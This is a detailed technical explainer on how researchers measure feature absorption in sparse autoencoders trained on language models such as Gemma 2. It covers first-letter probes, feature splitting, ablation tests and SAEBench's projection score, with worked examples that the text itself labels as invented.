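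To calculate any of these scores, researchers must decide what counts as firing. The simplest rule is to count any activation above zero. This fits how the SAE works, since a latent contributes to the reconstruction only when its activation is above zero. But weak activations can have little to do with the concept. In one of their own SAEs, Cao and colleagues found that latent 1343 fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". Under the above-zero rule, those political words would count as detections of time.

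The alternative is to learn a cut-off. A logistic regression probe trained on one latent predicts "yes" when $wz + c > 0$, which for a positive weight means when the activation $z$ exceeds $-c/w$. This filters out weak firing, but it also changes how the score treats partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but only weakly. Recall with a cut-off of zero counts this as a success. A cut-off at, say, half the latent's usual strength counts it as a miss, but doesn't distinguish it from the latent not firing at all. A learned cut-off also depends on how common the concept is in the training data.

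Kantamneni and colleagues use AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so they don't have to choose a cut-off. They also tested whether the strength of a latent's activation matters, by setting each latent to 1 if its activation exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. Probes trained on these on-off values did worse, at least when they took each latent's maximum over a whole text. Activation strength therefore seems to carry some information that the on-off values discard.

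### One letter, word by word

Latent 6510, the main "starts with S" latent in the Gemma Scope SAE from the `_short` example, has an F1 of 0.81. The following counts are invented, but they give the same score on a test set of 200 words:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S (20 words) | 15 | 5 |
| Starts with another letter (180 words) | 2 | 178 |

Precision is 15/17, or 0.88, recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and F1 is 30/37, or 0.81. These scores don't explain the five misses, so the next step is to list them. The details below are also invented, for a JumpReLU SAE in which this latent fires only if its value exceeds 3.0.

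| Missed word | Probe finds S in activation | Probe finds S in reconstruction | Latent's value before the cut-off | What else fires | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `_short` | yes | yes | −12.0 | a "short" latent | absorption |
| `_SALE` | yes | yes | −4.0 | a "starts with capital S" latent | splitting |
| `_sift` | yes | yes | 2.9 | several latents, weakly | cut-off slightly too high |
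| `_sphinx` | yes | no | 1.0 | nothing relevant | concept lost in the error term |
| `_sz` | no | no | 0.5 | nothing relevant | concept weak in the model |

Recall counts all five words as misses, but only `_short` looks like absorption, and the SAE didn't cause the miss on `_sz`. If the probe detects the other 19 S words, recall on those words is 15/19, or 0.79, and absorption accounts for at most one of the 19, or about 5%. Using the overall miss rate of 25% as a measure of absorption would overstate it by a factor of about five.

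Even `_short` is only a candidate at this stage, because a "short" latent will fire on the word "short" whether or not its decoder direction contains any of the S direction. To confirm absorption, researchers have to show that the latent carries the missing concept.

Choosing the wrong main latent would produce a different pattern of misses from absorption. If the researchers had picked the "starts with capital S" latent, it would miss nearly every lower-case S word, and the same other latent would fire on most of them. Many misses with one other latent firing on most of them are a reason to check the choice of main latent. Scattered misses, each with its own token-aligned latent, fit absorption better.

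For some concepts, the misses may include no standard absorption. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak looked for cases where the model relied on a single other latent instead of the main one for the concept "is capitalised", and found none among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B. kubadvorak suggests this is because the SAE spreads this very common concept over several latents.

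### Separating splitting from failure

The latent needn't fire on `_SALE` if the SAE has separate latents for capital and small S. This is feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept into parts that people can understand. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on words that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on words that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to find and describe, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent would be. An absorption test should therefore treat both as main latents and count a miss only when neither fires.

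To find such groups automatically, researchers raise $k$ in the k-sparse probe one step at a time:

1. Train the probe with $k = 1$. Its latent is the first main latent.
2. Add the next-best latent, retrain the probe and compare the F1 scores.
3. If F1 has risen by more than 0.03, add the new latent to the main set.
4. Repeat up to a fixed limit, which is $k = 10$ in *SAEBench*.

For L, F1 rose by about 0.08 when the second latent was added and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For N, which the SAE had not split, no step added as much as 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would therefore classify L as split and N as unsplit. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern very typical, and after inspecting latents by hand they judged that the whole range works well. They chose 0.03 because it is in the middle, and Karvonen and colleagues adopted it.

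The rule measures how much a latent adds to the score, but it doesn't check whether the latent's scope makes sense. If precision is perfect and recall is $r$, then F1 is $2r/(1+r)$. Suppose the main latent covers 90% of S words and a second latent, for words entirely in capitals, covers another 3%. F1 rises from 0.947 to 0.964, a gain of about 0.016. The second latent is an understandable split, and it would join the main set at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.03, where it would have to raise recall to about 95.6%. At 0.03, the words it covers would count as misses, and an absorption test might then record it as an absorber.

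With few test words, the rule can lead to the opposite mistake. In the 20-word example, adding the "starts with capital S" latent recovers `_SALE` and raises F1 from 0.811 to 0.842, just enough to pass. But adding the "short" latent recovers `_short` and raises F1 by the same amount. If the "short" latent is added, it counts as a main latent, and its absorption of `_short` is no longer counted. With 1,000 S words in the same proportions, one extra word would add less than 0.001 to F1. The rule is therefore much safer for common letters than for rare ones, where each added latent is worth inspecting by hand.

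### Latents against ordinary probes

Chanin and colleagues scored the first-letter latents in all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The F1 scores varied widely, but no SAE matched the reference probe.

The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the SAE was not. Chanin and colleagues reply that these latents look like first-letter detectors on inspection, so it is fair to test whether they behave that way. This seems right if the question is how far to trust a latent's label. The comparison is weaker as a criticism of the SAE as a whole, because it used only the best latent for each letter. If an SAE had split a letter across two latents, the better one's F1 would fall short of the probe's even if both worked perfectly.

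Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs a better chance by letting probes combine many latents. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising grammatical sentences and identifying front-page headlines, and ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they chose 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including plain logistic regression.

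With so many probes, an SAE probe was likely to score best on some task by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method for each task by its score on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. The second time, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower. Adding SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. With mislabelled training data, plain logistic regression also did better than SAE probes in a direct comparison. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

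An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, but its baseline may partly explain this. The study took each latent's maximum over the whole text instead of using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a sample of their tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the standard methods a better way of combining tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

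An SAE probe can lose because of absorption, because the concept is in the error term, or because 128 latents are too few, so these results don't measure absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their results do show that combining the most relevant latents usually recovers less than a simple probe on the original activation, for a much wider range of concepts than first letters.

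The researchers also found that a single latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, but many of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. They relabelled 1,000 sentences by a majority vote of three language models, which disagreed with the original labels on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent did better than both the 128-latent probe and plain logistic regression. First-letter labels don't have this problem, but for a concept that depends on human judgement, a "missed" example may have the wrong label.

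### High scores without a dedicated latent

A k-sparse probe can also score well when no latent represents the concept. For example, an SAE might have a perfect latent for every first letter except S. A probe with $k = 25$ can give all of these latents negative weights and predict S when none of them fires. It would identify S words perfectly, although the SAE has no S latent.

The score at $k = 1$ is more relevant to whether a concept has its own latent. Karvonen and colleagues report results for one, two and five latents but focus on one because a single latent per concept is easiest to interpret. But the chosen latent may track something that only correlates with the concept in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 for telling AI-written from human-written text. It fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end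 with a full stop. Another latent scored about 0.99 on each of three news topics, apparently because it responded to text length.

A latent can also be relevant to a concept but cover only part of it. In one task, latent 122774 detected the phrase "living room" in sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its automatic description mentioned living rooms and parlours. But when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase in English and 15 other languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The original test set could not have revealed this because all its sentences were in English.

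## The ablation test: does another latent cause the model's answer?

Chanin and colleagues use an ablation test to check whether a candidate such as the "short" latent carries the missing concept. They ask the model for a word's first letter, remove one latent at a time at the word's token, and measure how far the model's preference for the correct letter drops. If removing one latent outside the main set causes a clearly larger drop than removing any other, they count the word as absorbed.

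Probe scores alone are a poor guide to what removing a latent will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the change a probe implied for single latents with the effect of setting them to zero. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, removal mattered but the probe implied little or no change in 29% to 37% of cases. This was almost always because the latent never fired at the final token, the only one the probe read. The first-letter test avoids that mismatch by probing and intervening at the same token. But even where the paper's probe and ablation results agreed on the direction of the change, the probe overstated its size by a median factor of at least 7.5.

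### Measuring one latent's effect

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. For a word whose correct first letter is $y$, Chanin and colleagues measure the model's preference as

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the logit of capital letter $l$ and the sum runs over the 25 wrong letters. They subtract the average because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter.

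An exact ablation then works as follows:

1. Insert the SAE at the chosen layer, add its error term back to the reconstruction, and record $m$.
2. Set one latent to zero at the word's token and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the new $m$.
4. Take the difference. If $m$ has dropped, the latent was supporting the correct letter.

A drop is negative in the paper's main text but positive in the appendix's algorithm, which subtracts in the opposite order. The magnitude is the same.

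*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the step of adding the error term back. Without this step, reconstruction errors could change the model's answer before any latent was removed. Zero is a more sensible replacement value for a latent than for an ordinary neuron. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) explains that a latent is above zero only when it moves the activation away from its average, so setting it to zero removes just that contribution.

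Exact ablation is slow because each latent needs its own model run. Inactive latents can be skipped, but an SAE with an L0 of 59 still has about 59 active latents per token. Testing 200 words for each of 26 letters would take roughly 307,000 runs for a single SAE, and Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a search over nearly 600,000 latents, for which one run per latent was infeasible.

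Chanin and colleagues therefore estimate the effects with integrated gradients. The gradient $\partial m/\partial z_i$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as latent $i$ fires slightly more strongly. The method averages this gradient over several points between zero and the actual activations, then multiplies by the latent's activation:

$$\text{drop}_i \approx z_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\right|_{(k/N)\,z}$$

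Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$. The averaging matters when an effect levels off. Suppose a latent fires at 75, and $m$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of firing up to 20 and then stays flat. Removing the latent would lower $m$ by 8. The gradient at 75 is zero, so an estimate from that point alone would be zero. Three of the ten points used in the average (0, 7.5 and 15) lie on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.12 and the estimated drop is 9.

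Marks and colleagues found that in Pythia-70M, a small model, the single-gradient estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, where averaging helped significantly. The absorption test covers early layers, so the extra computation is worthwhile. For borderline words, researchers could also measure the effects of the top two latents exactly by ablating each one, which takes two more runs per word.

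### What happens on `_short`

The "starts with S" latent, 6510, doesn't activate on `_short`, although the reference probe detects S in the activation and Gemma 2 2B can spell the word. Latent 1085 activates instead. Its cosine with the probe direction is only 0.12, but it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would on another S word. This doesn't show that later layers use what latent 1085 writes into the residual stream.

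When Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents on `_short`, latent 1085 had an effect above 6, and every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400.

There was still another possible explanation. A "short" latent carries the word's identity as well as its first letter, and later layers might work out the letter from the identity. Removing the latent would then hurt the answer even if its S component played no part. To test this, the researchers separated the latent's decoder direction into a part along the probe direction $p$ and a remainder:

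$$d = (d \cdot p)\,p + d_{\perp}$$

They then ablated only the remainder, and the large effect disappeared. With a cosine of 0.12, the remainder has a length of $\sqrt{1 - 0.12^2} \approx 0.993$, so they had removed nearly everything the latent writes except its small S component. The model could still name the letter without the remainder, which is strong evidence that the S component caused the original effect. Removing only the S component should reproduce most of the original drop and would be a good second check.

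### From one word to a rate

To calculate the ablation absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues repeat the test for each letter:

1. Find the main latents with k-sparse probes, including any that come from feature splitting.
2. Keep the test words that the reference probe classifies correctly and on which every main latent is silent.
3. If there are more than 200 such words, draw a random sample of 200.
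4. Estimate the effect of each latent on each word with integrated gradients.
5. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest drop has a probe cosine above 0.025 and its drop is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose 1,000 test words start with S. The probe detects 950 of them, and no main latent fires on 120 of those. Of these 120 words, 60 pass the test in step 5, so absorption explains half of the cases the main latents miss. The absorption rate is 60/950, or 6.3%. The denominator includes the 830 words on which a main latent fires, so the rate is a share of all the words that the SAE could reasonably be expected to detect.

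The other 60 words could have failed the test for several reasons, and the pattern of effects helps to tell them apart:

| Pattern of effects | Possible explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Several latents have large, similar effects | They share the absorbed concept | Remove them together |
| One latent leads, but by less than 1.0 | Weak absorption, or an error in the estimate | Ablate the top two exactly |
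| The leading latent has a cosine of 0.025 or less | The model infers the letter from something else, such as the word's identity | Remove only the part outside the probe direction |
| No latent has much effect | The letter is in the error term, or the model isn't using this token to answer | Probe the reconstruction, and ask the model for the letter |

The words in the first two rows may be cases of absorption that the test is too strict to count. So if all 60 counted words are genuine cases, between 6.3% (60/950) and 12.6% (120/950) of words show full absorption. Words with partial absorption would add to this share, because they are among the 830 on which a main latent fires.

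Sampling adds uncertainty for letters with many silent cases. If a letter has 800 of them and 50 of the 200 sampled words pass, the estimate is 200 absorbed words, with a 95% range of roughly 160 to 240. If the probe detected 2,000 words with that letter, the absorption rate would be 10%, plus or minus two percentage points. This is accurate enough to show that absorption exists, but small differences between two SAEs on one letter could be due to chance.

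### How much depends on the thresholds

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and set each one well inside a range of values they expected to give similar results.

They think any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 would work about equally well. The absorbing latents they found mostly had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, and the threshold is mainly there to save computation by filtering out latents that clearly don't point along the probe direction. Passing it is weak evidence by itself. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so around one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025. Among 59 active latents, about seven would pass by chance. A cosine of 0.12 is nearly six standard deviations from zero.

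The required lead of 1.0 ensures both that the top latent has a strong effect and that no other latent comes close. Chanin and colleagues expect any value from 0.5 to 3.0 to work as well, and `_short` would pass easily at either end. However, the rule depends on the gap between the top two latents' effects, not on their total effect. A word counts as absorbed if the top two latents lower $m$ by 1.2 and 0.1, but not if they lower it by 3.0 and 2.5.

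The lead is also measured in logits, whose scale can differ between models. A drop of 1.0 cuts the odds of the correct letter against a typical wrong one by a factor of about 2.7 in any model, but it may matter much less in a model whose leads are usually large than in one whose leads are usually small. The safe range came from inspecting Gemma, so researchers who use the test on other models should recheck it.

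The result also depends on what we subtract from the correct letter's logit. If we subtract the mean logit of the wrong letters, the test can miss a case in which the model switches confidently to one wrong answer. Suppose the correct letter, S, has a logit of 20 and every other letter has 10, and removing a latent raises T to 22 without changing the rest. The model now prefers T, but the mean of the wrong letters rises only from 10 to 10.48, so $m$ drops by 0.48. If we subtract the highest wrong logit instead, $m$ drops by 12, from 10 to −2.

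Chanin and colleagues calculated absorption rates both ways for the Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 0 to 3. The curves had nearly the same shape, and the mean version gave slightly lower rates. Confident switches to a single wrong letter therefore seem to make little difference to the measured rate, at least for this task and these layers.

### Where the test stops working

The test needs a prompt that reliably gets the model to answer with a single token. If the model can't do the task, there is little correct behaviour to disrupt by removing a latent. kubadvorak found that the measured first-letter rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 0.53 to 0.97. A worse prompt doesn't change how the SAE represents S words, so a low rate can result from a bad prompt or a weak model. Comparisons of rates across models should include task accuracy.

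The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. In the prompt `dog has the first letter:`, the researchers intervene at `_dog`, but the model answers at the last token. At some point, the model's attention heads, which copy information between tokens, have to move the letter from `_dog` to the end of the prompt. In layers after that, changing the activation at `_dog` has little effect on the answer.

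Chanin and colleagues located this point with activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen tokens and layers and tracks the change in the output. On a sample prompt, Gemma 2 2B moved the letter at around layer 18, so they applied the test only to layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. They believe absorption continues in later layers, where an SAE can still encode `_short` without its "starts with S" latent. A rate of zero at layer 20 would therefore not show whether absorption occurs in that layer's SAE.

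The cut-off probably isn't sharp. If some attention heads copy the letter earlier than others, effects at the word's token will shrink before layer 18, and some absorbed words will fall below the required lead. The measured absorption rate could then fall just before the cut-off because of how the model moves information, even if the SAEs absorb just as much. The cut-off could also differ for another model, concept or prompt, so researchers need to repeat the patching experiment for each new setting.

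### Is the rate conservative?

Chanin and colleagues call their metric a conservative baseline and think it probably underestimates absorption. They wanted to show that absorption occurs in real SAEs, so they counted only the clearest cases, in which the main latents do not activate at all and a single latent dominates. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

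However, the test misses partial absorption, as well as shared absorption, in which several latents make up for the missing one. Karvonen and colleagues report that in some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial, shared or both. Chanin and colleagues describe how to relax the test by counting several latents together or by allowing the main latents to fire a little, but each change requires another threshold, and they saw no principled way to choose how many latents to allow.

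An undercount is a bigger problem when researchers compare SAEs, because its size can vary from one SAE to another. Suppose one SAE fully absorbs 60 of 950 words, while another fully absorbs 20 and partially absorbs 80. The second has more affected words (100 against 60), but its measured rate is lower (2.1% against 6.3%). A new training method could therefore lower the rate just by turning full absorption into partial absorption.

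The test can also overcount absorption by including ordinary feature splitting. This may happen if the main set leaves out a latent for S words written in all capitals. If such words made up 3% of the 1,000 in the example, they could account for up to 30 of the 60 cases counted as absorption.

Word identity could also cause overcounting. Chanin and colleagues ruled it out for `_short` by ablating only the part of latent 1085 outside the probe direction, but the standard rate omits this step and relies on the cosine threshold, which many unrelated latents would pass by chance. Repeating this ablation for every word that passes, or for a random sample, would show how often the S component is responsible.

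This concern is greater for concepts that a model can infer from a word's meaning. If the task is to name the category of `_dog`, removing a "dog" latent could stop the model from answering "animal" because later layers no longer have the information that the word is "dog", even if the latent's decoder direction contains almost none of the "animal" direction. First letters are somewhat safer, since spelling has little to do with meaning, but a model can still learn which letter each token starts with.

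For other concepts, the test may find nothing. kubadvorak reports a rate of zero for "is capitalised" on Gemma 2 9B. A poor prompt or layer does not fully explain this, because the model did the task with an accuracy of 0.91 and the test gave a rate of 0.045 for spelling at the same layer. When kubadvorak lowered spelling accuracy to about 0.9 to match, that rate was still between 0.017 and 0.035. With 273 candidate words, the zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. It makes a single dominant substitute unlikely, but several latents could still share the concept, and its projection score was above zero.

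Some researchers measure absorption without intervention. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses only labels and latent activations, and treats two-letter beginnings such as "st" as children of the first letter. In one case it finds absorption on 35% of a letter's tokens. This is much higher than the rates above, but it is a single case under a different definition. Activations alone also can't show which latents caused the model's answer.

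Removing the need for labels is harder. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes a search for pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B that have similar effects on a later SAE but never fire on the same token. A "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent that absorbs it should form such a pair. Some of the pairs found were unrelated, and others fired together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. The search also found pairs of single-token latents, such as one for "Barack" and one for "Obama", which have similar effects and never fire together because they respond to different tokens. Looking for similar effects didn't separate absorption from these other cases, so the ablation test still needs a concept that researchers have chosen and labelled in advance.

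## The projection test: how much of the concept other latents carry

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with arithmetic in *SAEBench* because the ablation test has limits in late layers and when absorption is partial or shared. Their test compares how much of the concept's direction comes from the main latents and how much from other latents. Each word gets a projection absorption score between 0 and 1.

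Chanin and colleagues had outlined this approach in an appendix. Researchers could relax their metric to count partial and shared absorption, and could also replace the ablation with a requirement that an absorbing latent supply some minimum share of the activation's projection on the probe direction. But they think it is better to count only words on which the main latents don't activate if the question is whether absorption harms the SAE as a classifier.

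### How the score works

The activation's projection on the probe direction splits into one contribution from each latent, plus the decoder bias and the error term. For a given word, let $a$ be the model's activation and $p$ the probe direction, with length one. Latent $i$ fires at strength $z_i$ and has decoder direction $d_i$, also with length one. The score depends on three quantities:

$$P = a\cdot p, \qquad M = \sum_{i\in S_{main}} z_i\,(d_i\cdot p), \qquad B = \sum_{i\in S_{abs}} z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$$

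$P$ is the projection of the whole activation, $M$ is the part from the main latents ($S_{main}$), and $B$ is the part from the latents that count as absorbing ($S_{abs}$). A latent qualifies for $S_{abs}$ if it is outside the main set, contributes positively, and has a cosine similarity with the probe of at least $\tau_{ps}$. If more than $A_{max}$ latents qualify, only the $A_{max}$ with the largest contributions are included.

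A word can score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

1. The reference probe classifies it correctly.
2. $M < P$, so the main latents don't account for the whole projection.
3. $B/P \geq \tau_{pa}$, so the absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share of it.

The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{B}{B+M}.$$

Words that meet the first condition but fail either of the others score 0. Words that the probe gets wrong don't count. The SAE's overall score is an average over the remaining words, and Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this average so that higher is better, as in their other tests. A score of 0.05 appears on their graphs as 0.95.

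The table applies the formula to four invented words with the same activation projection, assuming no minimum share. "Everything else" means the decoder bias, the error term and any latents with negative contributions.

| $P$ | Main latents, $M$ | Absorbing latents, $B$ | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | +1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 3 | −2.9 | 0.23 |
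| 10 | 10.1 | 3 | −3.1 | 0 |

The first row resembles `_short`, and the second shows partial absorption, which the ablation test would miss. The score is the same whether the 3 units come from one latent or five.

The test works at every layer because it needs only the activation and the SAE. Researchers still put each word in a prompt, but they don't look at the model's answer, so a poor prompt matters less. When kubadvorak compared better and worse spelling prompts, the ablation rate rose with the model's accuracy, but a rate based on projections stayed around 0.60. Karvonen and colleagues report that their absorption test takes about 26 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after 33 minutes of setup, on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

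The drawback is that researchers no longer have evidence that the model uses what the absorbing latents write, since a latent can point partly along the probe direction without affecting any of the model's answers.

### Why the score jumps to zero

The last two rows of the table are almost the same, but the score drops from 0.23 to 0. The second condition compares $M$ with $P$, whereas the formula compares $M$ with $B$, and $B$ isn't the same as the amount the main latents leave over.

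If the main and absorbing latents supplied the whole projection, $B$ would equal $P - M$ and the score would be $(P-M)/P$, which falls smoothly to zero as $M$ approaches $P$. At $M = 9.9$ it would be 0.01. In the table, however, everything else contributes −2.9 at that point, which cancels nearly all of the 3 units from the absorbing latents. The formula includes the 3 but leaves out the −2.9. The score jumps by $B/(B+P)$ at $M = P$, so the jump grows with $B$.

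Averaging over thousands of words makes the jump harder to see but doesn't remove its effect. Suppose $P = 10$ and $B = 3$ on every word, and one SAE's main latents contribute 9.8, giving a score of 0.23. If a second SAE's main latents fire 5% more strongly but its latents are otherwise the same, they contribute 10.29 and the score is 0, even though the second SAE doesn't separate the concept any better. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, so SAEs trained with it are more likely to be on the side of the jump where the score is positive.

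Capping $B$ at $P - M$ would remove the jump. The second row of the table would still score 0.33, and the third would score 0.01.

Leaving out the decoder bias causes a separate problem. Suppose the main latent contributes 5 units of the S direction to an S word, another latent contributes 2, and the bias adds −3 on every word. With no error, $P$ is 4. The main latent's 5 units exceed this, so the word scores 0, although the other latent carries 2/7 of the concept. If the bias added +3 instead, $P$ would be 10 and the same word would score 0.29. Researchers could avoid this by subtracting the bias's contribution from $P$ before applying the second and third conditions.

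Leaving out the error term can make a loss of information look like absorption. If the main latents contribute 2, another latent contributes 1, and the error term contributes 7, the score is 1/3, the same as in the second row of the table, where the SAE captured nearly all of the concept.

The score can be above zero even when the positive and negative contributions from latents outside the main set cancel exactly. Suppose the main latents contribute 9, the bias contributes 1, some other latents contribute +3 in total, and the rest contribute −3. The score is then 3/12, or 0.25.

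### The published settings

In their table of settings, Karvonen and colleagues set the minimum share $\tau_{pa}$ to 0, the minimum cosine $\tau_{ps}$ to −1, and the maximum number of absorbing latents $A_{max}$ to the size of the dictionary. These settings exclude nothing, because a share of a positive projection is never below 0 and the other two values are also the limits of their ranges. Any latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if its contribution is positive, even if its cosine with the probe is only 0.001.

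This has an odd effect when the main latents are inactive, because $M$ is then zero and the score is $B/B = 1$ however small $B$ is. For example, the SAE might almost entirely lose a word's first letter, leaving 9.8 of the 10 units of projection in the error term and 0.2 spread over unrelated latents. The word would still score 1, the same as `_short`. With a minimum share of 0.4, it would score 0, because the other latents supply only 2% of the projection.

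Other descriptions of the benchmark give stricter settings. In the December 2024 post that announced a trial version, Karvonen and colleagues required a single latent to have a cosine of at least 0.025 and to supply at least 40% of the projection. *AbsTopK* (2025) identifies these thresholds as the original *SAEBench* settings. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) describes separate rules for two outputs, the graded score and "full absorption", which counts words whose main latents do not activate.

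| Description | Minimum cosine | Minimum share | Latents that can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial version, December 2024 | 0.025 | 0.4 | one |
| *SAEBench* paper, 2025 | −1 | 0 | all |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, graded score | 0.1 | 0.4 | up to three |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, full absorption | 0.025 | 0.4 | one, with main latents silent |

These differences can change the results. Under the paper's settings, the partly absorbed word with $P = 10$, $M = 6$ and $B = 3$ scores 0.33. With a minimum share of 0.4 it scores 0, because $B$ is only 30% of $P$. The stricter rule adds a second jump at $B = 4$, where the score rises from 0 to 0.4.

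An April 2025 results file on Hugging Face suggests that the benchmark's software used stricter settings than the paper lists. The file covers an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and gives an "absorption fraction" and a "full absorption rate" for each letter. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that the absorption fraction is the one that detects partial absorption.

| Letter | Words the probe got right | Absorption fraction | Full absorption rate |
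|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2,766 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| S | 2,860 | 0.084 | 0.056 |
| A | 2,644 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| V | 795 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Average of all 26 letters | | 0.052 | 0.037 |

In the file, the absorption fraction is lower than the full absorption rate for six letters, including A and V. This could not happen under the paper's settings, because every fully absorbed word would have a graded score of 1. V has four fully absorbed words but an absorption fraction of exactly zero.

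The rules that Dalili and Mahdavi describe would produce this pattern. A latent with a cosine of 0.05 can count towards full absorption but not towards the graded score, which requires at least 0.1. Absorbing latents typically have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so the graded score excludes some of them, perhaps including the ones for these four V words.

The file's overall figures are simple averages of the letters' results, so the 103 words for X count as much as the 2,860 for S. Results also vary widely between letters. The absorption fraction for C is four times the average, and C accounts for 358 of the 1,284 fully absorbed words. The file's settings include a minimum F1 of 0.6 for the reference probe, which the paper doesn't mention and which is low for a probe used as the standard for everything else.

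Very different SAEs can have the same average. If one SAE fully absorbs 50 of 1,000 words and scores 0 on the rest, and another scores 0.05 on every word, both average 0.05. But the second SAE's main latents may fire on every word. The full absorption rate would be 5% for the first SAE and 0% for the second, so reporting both the average and the rate is useful.

A published score should come with all three cut-offs and the version of the software that produced it, so that readers can compare it with scores from other papers. According to the package's page, SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the code will keep changing as the libraries it relies on change, and a separate fixed version reproduces the paper's results.

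### How much unrelated latents add

With the paper's settings, an SAE can get a substantial score without any absorption, because unrelated latents rarely have a cosine of exactly zero with the probe. About half have a small positive cosine, and the score counts all of those that fire.

We can estimate the size of this background by treating the unrelated decoder directions as random. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we count negative values as zero, the average is

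$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\cos)] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}.$$

For Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, this is about 0.0083, which is tiny for one latent. But if an SAE has an L0 of 59 and its active latents fire at $\bar{z}$ on average, their expected contribution is

$$B_{background} \approx 59 \times 0.0083 \times \bar{z} \approx 0.49\,\bar{z},$$

or about half of one average activation. A perfectly aligned latent firing at half the average strength would contribute the same amount.

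The effect on the score depends on how strongly the main latent fires relative to the unrelated latents. Suppose no latent has absorbed anything, and the main latent fires at 15 with a cosine of 0.60, so it contributes 9 units. If the unrelated latents fire at 5 on average, they add about 2.5 units, and a word that meets the second condition scores 0.21. If they fire at 15 on average, they add about 7.4 units, and the word scores 0.45.

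Not every word would get this score. The unrelated latents' positive and negative contributions have the same expected size, so they roughly cancel in $P$. If the bias and the error term were both zero, $P$ would be slightly above $M$ on about half the words and slightly below it on the rest. The average score would then be around 0.1 in the first case and a little over 0.2 in the second. A positive bias or error would raise $P$ above $M$ on more words.

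This background also suggests that the results file doesn't reflect the paper's settings. If every small positive contribution counted, an average of exactly zero for V would be very unlikely with dozens of active latents and 795 words.

Raising the minimum cosine reduces the background. Only one in nine unrelated latents passes a minimum of 0.025, but those that pass are among the best aligned and make up about half of the total positive contribution. A minimum of 0.1, at 4.8 standard deviations, removes practically all of the background but also misses real absorbers with lower cosines.

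The background also depends on the model's size. In a model with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 small, the average positive part is 0.0144, so 59 active latents would add about 0.85 times an average activation. Under the paper's settings, a smaller model could therefore have a higher score even if its SAE absorbed no more.

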